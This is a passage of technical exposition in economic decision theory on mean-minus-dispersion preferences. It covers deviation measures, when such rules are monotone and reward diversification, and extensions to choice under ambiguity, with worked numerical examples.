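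The dealer and the supervisor make a stronger case against the full demand, but none of this justifies powers of variance below 1/2, because the measures that Castagnoli and colleagues defend all allow mixing with cash. A defence of the low powers would have to start from something like a fixed burden of bearing any risk, such as the time it takes to monitor an investment. Half a risk would then be as burdensome as a whole one, so holding either all cash or all of the risky asset would make sense. As p approaches zero, v^p approaches a constant penalty of 1 on every risk. With p = 1/4, though, the penalty still grows with the stake, so a fixed burden explains only part of it.

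## Mean minus other measures of dispersion

The proof that a convex penalty rewards diversification used only three properties of the standard deviation. Adding a sure amount does not change it, it grows in proportion to the stake, and the standard deviation of a mix is at most the weighted average of the parts' standard deviations. Other measures of dispersion have the same properties, and with some of them the rule never ranks more money below less.

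### Deviation measures

Rockafellar, Uryasev and Zabarankin (2006), in *Generalized deviations in risk analysis*, studied these measures as a class. A deviation measure D gives each payoff a number such that

- D(X + c) = D(X) for every sure amount c;
- D(X) is zero if X is a sure amount and positive otherwise;
- D(λX) = λD(X) for every λ ≥ 0;
- D(X + Y) ≤ D(X) + D(Y).

Together, the last two conditions make D convex, because D(λX + (1 − λ)Y) is at most D(λX) + D((1 − λ)Y), which equals λD(X) + (1 − λ)D(Y). Standard deviation is a deviation measure, but variance is not, because doubling the stake quadruples it.

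A deviation measure can treat gains and losses differently. The downside semideviation is the square root of the expected squared shortfall below the mean, so it ignores how far a payoff rises above its mean. The gap E[X] − min X depends only on the mean and the worst outcome, min X. Half the mean absolute deviation, E|X − E[X]|/2, is also a deviation measure. The table applies these measures to Y and to the free ticket with a one-in-ten chance of 100, which has mean 10.

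| Measure | Y | Ticket | Mean minus measure, for the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1 | 30 | −20 |
| Downside semideviation | 0.71 | 9.49 | 0.51 |
| Half the mean absolute deviation | 0.5 | 9 | 1 |
| Gap between mean and worst outcome | 1 | 10 | 0 |

Nine tenths of the ticket's variance comes from the chance of winning. Under the other three measures, a rare win does not add more to the penalty than to the mean, so none of them gives the free ticket a negative value.

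### When more money is never worse

*Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* studies rules of the form

V(X) = E[X] − g(D(X)),

where the weighting function g starts at g(0) = 0 and never decreases, and D depends only on the distribution of the payoff. If D is the standard deviation, g is the penalty called h earlier.

The paper finds that such a rule is monotone exactly when two conditions hold. First, some positive multiple of D never exceeds the gap between the mean and the worst outcome. Second, when D is rescaled to the largest such multiple, g has a slope of at most 1, so that g(t) − g(s) ≤ t − s whenever s < t.

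To see why these conditions are enough, let X' be at least as high as X in every state, and let W = X' − X. Since W is never negative,

D(X') ≤ D(X) + D(W) ≤ D(X) + E[W] − min W ≤ D(X) + E[W].

Moving from X to X' therefore raises D by at most E[W], which is how much it raises the mean. The penalty rises by no more than D does, so the value cannot fall.

The limit on the slope is also necessary. Suppose a payoff W has worst outcome 0, mean 1 and a deviation of 1, or as close to 1 as D allows. Raising the stake in W from s to t raises both the mean and the deviation by about t − s. If g rises by more than that, the value falls even though the person gets at least as much money in every state and more in some.

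The standard deviation fails the condition on D. For a ticket that wins a prize with probability q, the ratio of the standard deviation to the gap between the mean and the lowest payoff is √((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero. The ratio is √(1 − q) for the downside semideviation and 1 − q for half the mean absolute deviation, and neither exceeds 1.

These rules are also strongly risk averse. Two identically distributed payoffs have the same mean and deviation. Because D is convex, a mix of them is worth at least as much as either one. He and colleagues proved that anyone who weakly prefers every such mix to its components is strongly risk averse, given a mild continuity condition that these rules satisfy.

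### Deductibles and caps

Monotonicity limits how steep g can be but does not affect its curvature. The rule rewards diversification exactly when g is convex, by the same argument as for the standard deviation.

*Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* also describes all the convex weighting functions that keep the rule monotone. Each one is the average of max(d − τ, 0) over some distribution of thresholds τ, multiplied by a constant of at most 1, where d is the payoff's deviation. With a single threshold, τ works like an insurance deductible. The person values a payoff at its mean if its deviation is below τ, and otherwise subtracts a penalty only for the excess.

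Replacing each deductible with a cap, min(d, τ), gives concave weighting functions. A cap and a deductible with the same threshold add up to the full penalty, d. If τ has an exponential distribution with mean 1, the deductibles average to d − 1 + exp(−d) and the caps to 1 − exp(−d). Both rules are monotone and strongly risk averse, but only the one with deductibles rewards diversification.

### A cap on the gap to the worst outcome

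The difference is easiest to see with a threshold of 1 when D is the gap between the mean and the worst outcome. The capped penalty gives

V(X) = E[X] − min(1, E[X] − min X) = max(E[X] − 1, min X).

More money never lowers the mean or the worst outcome, so this rule is monotone. A mean-preserving spread does not change the mean and cannot raise the worst outcome, so the rule is also strongly risk averse.

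The reference pair cannot show a dislike of mixing here, because every mix of X and Y pays at least as much as X in every state, so no monotone rule can rank it below X. A more useful pair is a sure 1 and a bet that pays 0 or 4 with equal chance. The bet has mean 2 and worst outcome 0, so it is worth max(1, 0) = 1, the same as the sure amount. The last column below gives values under a deductible of 1, where V(X) is the smaller of E[X] and min X + 1.

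| Share in the bet | Amounts | Mean | Value with the cap | Value with the deductible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.75 or 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 0.5 or 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 0.25 or 3.25 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 0 or 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Selling half of the bet lowers the expected money by 0.5 and reduces the gap from 2 to 1. Under the cap, the penalty stays at 1, so the seller gets nothing in return. Under the deductible, the sale reduces the penalty from 1 to 0.

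The capped rule describes someone who can pay a fee of 1 to exchange any payoff for its mean, and who otherwise values the payoff at its worst outcome. The fee is the same for half of the bet as for all of it. This person also dislikes mixing much more than the one in the numerical example of Dekel's functional, where the worst mix lowered the value by about 1 percent.

Fees of this kind are more typical than they may seem. An earlier version of *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* cites a theorem by Mao and Wang (2020) on monotone, strongly risk-averse rules under which adding a sure amount to a payoff changes its value by that amount. Stated for payoffs, the theorem is that each such rule gives every payoff the highest value it receives from any rule in some family of concave rules. Here the concave rules are E[X] − 1 and min X. Both reward diversification, but the rule that takes the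 higher of their two values for each payoff does not.

The cap causes the failure, not the use of the worst outcome. The failure persists if half the mean absolute deviation replaces the gap. A sure 3 and a bet that pays 0 or 8 are then each worth 3, but their equal mix is worth only 2.5.

The worst outcome also has a weakness, because it does not depend on probabilities. An equal mix of any number of independent copies of the 0-or-4 bet can still pay 0, so its value under the capped rule is 1 however many copies there are. If the rule instead subtracts half the mean absolute deviation, with the same cap, one copy is worth 1, an equal mix of two is worth 1.5, and the value approaches the mean of 2 as more copies are added.

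### Equal means and the choice of risky assets

Even with a cap, a person never objects to mixing two equally valued payoffs that have the same mean. Such payoffs carry the same penalty, and because D is convex, the deviation of the mix is at most the larger of their deviations. Since g never decreases, the penalty on the mix is no higher. The curvature of g therefore matters only when the means differ.

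The same split appears in the axioms. *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* assumes that a person likes to mix equally valued payoffs when their means are equal, but does not assume this when the means differ. The other axioms include monotonicity and strong risk aversion. They also require the ranking of two payoffs to stay the same when the same sure amount is added to both and, if their means are equal, when both are multiplied by the same stake. Together, the axioms yield exactly the monotone rules E[X] − g(D(X)) with g strictly increasing. A cap makes g flat beyond the threshold, and the paper leaves open which axioms would describe rules with flat stretches.

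Andreas Löffler gave axioms for mean-variance preferences in 1996. Grechuk and colleagues extended the approach to deviation measures in *Mean-Deviation Analysis in the Theory of Choice* (2012). Schoch's *Generalised mean-risk preferences* (2017) gives one set of axioms for a known deviation measure and another for recovering the measure from a person's preferences.

Schoch's preferences describe investors who always choose the same personal "master portfolio" of risky assets and combine it with a safe asset. As in Tobin's argument for the standard deviation, this is because every deviation measure grows in proportion to the stake. If cash returns nothing, the best risky mix has the highest ratio of mean return to deviation, whatever g is. The curvature of g affects only how much money they put into that mix.

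Different deviation measures can lead to different master portfolios. Suppose asset A gains 3 or loses 1 with equal chance, and an independent asset B gains 9 with probability 1/5 and loses 1 otherwise. Both have mean 1, so the best mix is the one with the lowest deviation:

| Measure | Best share of B in the risky mix | Deviation of the best mix | Deviation of A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 20% | 1.79 | 2 |
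| Downside semideviation | 20% to 50% | 1.26 | 1.41 |
| Gap between mean and worst outcome | any share | 2 | 2 |

Under the standard deviation, B's rare large gain counts as risk, which limits the share of B. The semideviation allows a much larger share. Under the gap, diversifying between these independent assets brings no benefit, because both can lose 1 at the same time. Schoch argues for other measures partly because of such differences. The standard theory implies that if everyone used mean and variance, all investors would hold the same risky portfolio, but they do not.

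### Choice when the odds are unknown

People often have to choose without knowing the odds. In a well-known example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or green" than on "red or green". No single set of probabilities explains both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite.

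Grant and Polak (2011), in *Mean-Dispersion Preferences and Constant Absolute Uncertainty Aversion*, extend the idea of mean minus dispersion to such choices. The objects of choice are acts, which specify a consequence for each state. The value of an act f is

V(f) = μ − ρ(d),

where μ is the mean utility of f under a given baseline probability, and d lists the differences between the utility in each state and that mean. The function ρ measures dispersion, with ρ(0) = 0, and can treat two equally probable states differently.

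*Vector Expected Utility and Attitudes Toward Variation* (Siniscalchi, 2009) gives an example that fits Ellsberg's urn. The baseline probability of each colour is 1/3, utility equals money, and ρ is one third of the difference between the amounts paid on blue and on green. A $10 bet on red is worth $3.33, and one on blue is worth nothing. A bet on "red or green" is worth $3.33, and one on "blue or green" is worth $6.67. A person with these preferences values each bet as if all 60 balls of unknown colour were whichever colour was worse for the bettor.

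The preferences Grant and Polak study have what they call constant absolute uncertainty aversion. Adding the same amount of utility in every state leaves the deviations from the mean unchanged, so it raises V by that amount. The uncertainty premium, the mean utility a person would give up to remove all uncertainty, is ρ(d) however well off the person is.

Because of this property, the earlier argument about adding sure amounts applies here too. If utility can shift as far as needed, a person likes every mix of equally good acts exactly when ρ is convex. *Aggregate then evaluate* (2025) traces the requirement that a person like such mixes to 1989 work by David Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa, who called it uncertainty aversion. In the urn example, a bet on blue and a bet on green are each worth nothing, but a mix of half of each pays $5 if the ball is not red and is worth $3.33.

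### Complete hedges and partial ones

Siniscalchi also assumes that ρ is symmetric, so reversing the sign of every deviation does not change the penalty. Two acts are complementary if their utilities have the same sum in every state. An equal mixture of the two then has the same utility in every state, so it is a complete hedge.

Suppose two complementary acts are equally good. By symmetry they have the same penalty ρ(d), so they have the same mean utility μ. The hedge is worth μ and each act alone is worth μ − ρ(d). The person therefore likes all such hedges if ρ is never negative. Siniscalchi proves that the converse holds if utility is unbounded in at least one direction.

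ρ is nonnegative exactly when there is an expected-utility maximiser who accepts an act in place of a sure consequence whenever this person does, a condition that resembles weak risk aversion. A symmetric convex ρ is nonnegative, because ρ(0) = 0 is at most the average of ρ(d) and ρ(−d). But a nonnegative ρ need not be convex, so a person can like every complete hedge and still dislike some partial ones.

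Siniscalchi discusses an example by Mark Machina that gives a reason to allow this. States 1 and 2 together have probability 1/2, as do states 3 and 4, but nobody knows how the probability divides within either pair. Four acts pay the following amounts, in thousands of dollars:

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| f₂ | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| f₃ | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
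| f₄ | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Machina conjectured that people might prefer f₂ to f₁ and f₃ to f₄, and an experiment by Olivier L'Haridon and Laetitia Placido supported this. Only the unknown division between states 3 and 4 matters for f₂, while both unknown divisions matter for f₁.

To see what this implies for mixing, suppose each state has baseline probability 1/4, so that every act has mean 4. An act's value is its mean minus a penalty of √(1 + t/4) − 1 for each pair of states, where t is the difference between the two amounts. The differences are 4 and 4 for f₁ but 0 and 8 for f₂, so f₁ is worth about 3.17 and f₂ about 3.27. By symmetry, f₃ is worth the same as f₂, and f₄ the same as f₁.

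Half of f₂ plus half of f₃ pays 2, 6, 6 and 2. Its differences are 4 and 4, so it is worth 3.17, less than either f₂ or f₃. Yet this person likes complete hedges, such as half of f₂ plus half of the act that pays 4, 4, 0 and 8, which together pay 4 for certain.

With a convex penalty on each difference, f₁ would be at least as good as f₂. Siniscalchi reports more generally that several standard models, including two that reward all mixing, cannot produce Machina's pattern. The experiment is therefore evidence against requiring preferences to reward all mixing when probabilities are unknown. It provides less evidence about known probabilities, since all four acts have the same distribution under the baseline probability.

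### When the premium depends on the mean

A constant premium may be unrealistic. Wealthier people tend to worry less about a given monetary risk. Chambers, Grant and colleagues (2011) argue in *A Two-Parameter Model of Dispersion Aversion* that people with higher mean utility may likewise worry less about a given dispersion of utility. They let the value V be any function φ(μ, ρ) that rises with the mean μ and never rises with the dispersion ρ, provided that V remains monotone. Their ρ is symmetric and, like a deviation measure, convex and proportional to the stake. The premium is constant exactly when φ equals μ minus an increasing function of ρ.

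As with known probabilities, the only mixing the axioms require a person to welcome is between equally good acts with the same mean. Since the theory starts without probabilities, it defines the mean through preferences. In the simplest case, a sure consequence x is the mean of an act f if there is another act g, exactly as good as f, such that a half-and-half mixture of f and g gives x in every state.

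Whether a person welcomes all mixes also depends on the shape of their indifference curves. These can be drawn with dispersion on the horizontal axis and mean utility on the vertical one, as Tobin did with the standard deviation. Mixing two acts gives the average of their means and at most the average of their dispersions. So if the curves never flatten as dispersion grows, a mix of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. If a curve flattens somewhere, the person dislikes some mix of two acts that differ only in stake and a sure amount of utility.

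An example in the paper has such flattening curves. Utility runs from −1 to 1, ρ is the mean absolute deviation, and

φ(μ, ρ) = μ − κ(μ) ln(1 + ρ),

where κ falls from 1/4 at the lowest mean to 0 at the highest. The premium for a given dispersion therefore shrinks as the mean rises. If κ is fixed at 1/4 instead, the premium is constant, as in preferences that Haluk Ergin and Faruk Gul proposed. An act with utility −1 or 1, each with probability 1/2, is then worth −0.173. Mixing it equally with a sure utility of −0.173 gives a mean of −0.087 and a dispersion of 0.5, so the mix is worth about −0.188, less than either. Letting κ fall with the mean does not help, because the curves still flatten everywhere.

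Chambers and colleagues divide the search for the best act into two steps. They first find the lowest dispersion available for each mean, then choose the best combination of mean and dispersion. The first step is manageable because ρ is convex. For the second, they assume that the indifference curves do not flatten, so the best choice lies where a curve touches the frontier of available combinations. If the curves flatten, such a point can be worse than its neighbours, and the best choice may lie at an end of the frontier, as it did for Tobin's plungers.
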